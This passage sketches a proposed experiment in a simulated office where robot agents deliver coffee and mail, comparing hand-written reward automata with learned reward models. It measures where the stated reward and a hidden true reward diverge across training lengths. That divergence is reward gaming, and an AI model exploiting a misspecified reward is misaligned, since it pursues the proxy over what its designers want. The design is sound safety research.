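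A suitable experiment could use a simulated office in which robots deliver coffee and mail, with spills, decorations and other details that the instructions don't mention. The simulator would record the true reward without showing it to the agents. Many teams would receive the same task description and the same number of working hours. Half would write automata, and half would train reward models with memory by comparing recordings. The experiment needs many teams because a single forgotten event could decide any one team's result.

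All agents would use the same learning algorithm and a policy network with the same kind of memory. The researchers would record the stated reward and the true reward at several levels of optimisation, for example after 1, 10 and 100 million steps, to see where the two begin to diverge. They would also need to run each kind of objective twice, once with perfect event labels as input and once with camera images. If automata did better only with perfect labels, the advantage would depend on reliable event detection. If they also did better with images, the fixed transitions would probably explain part of the advantage.
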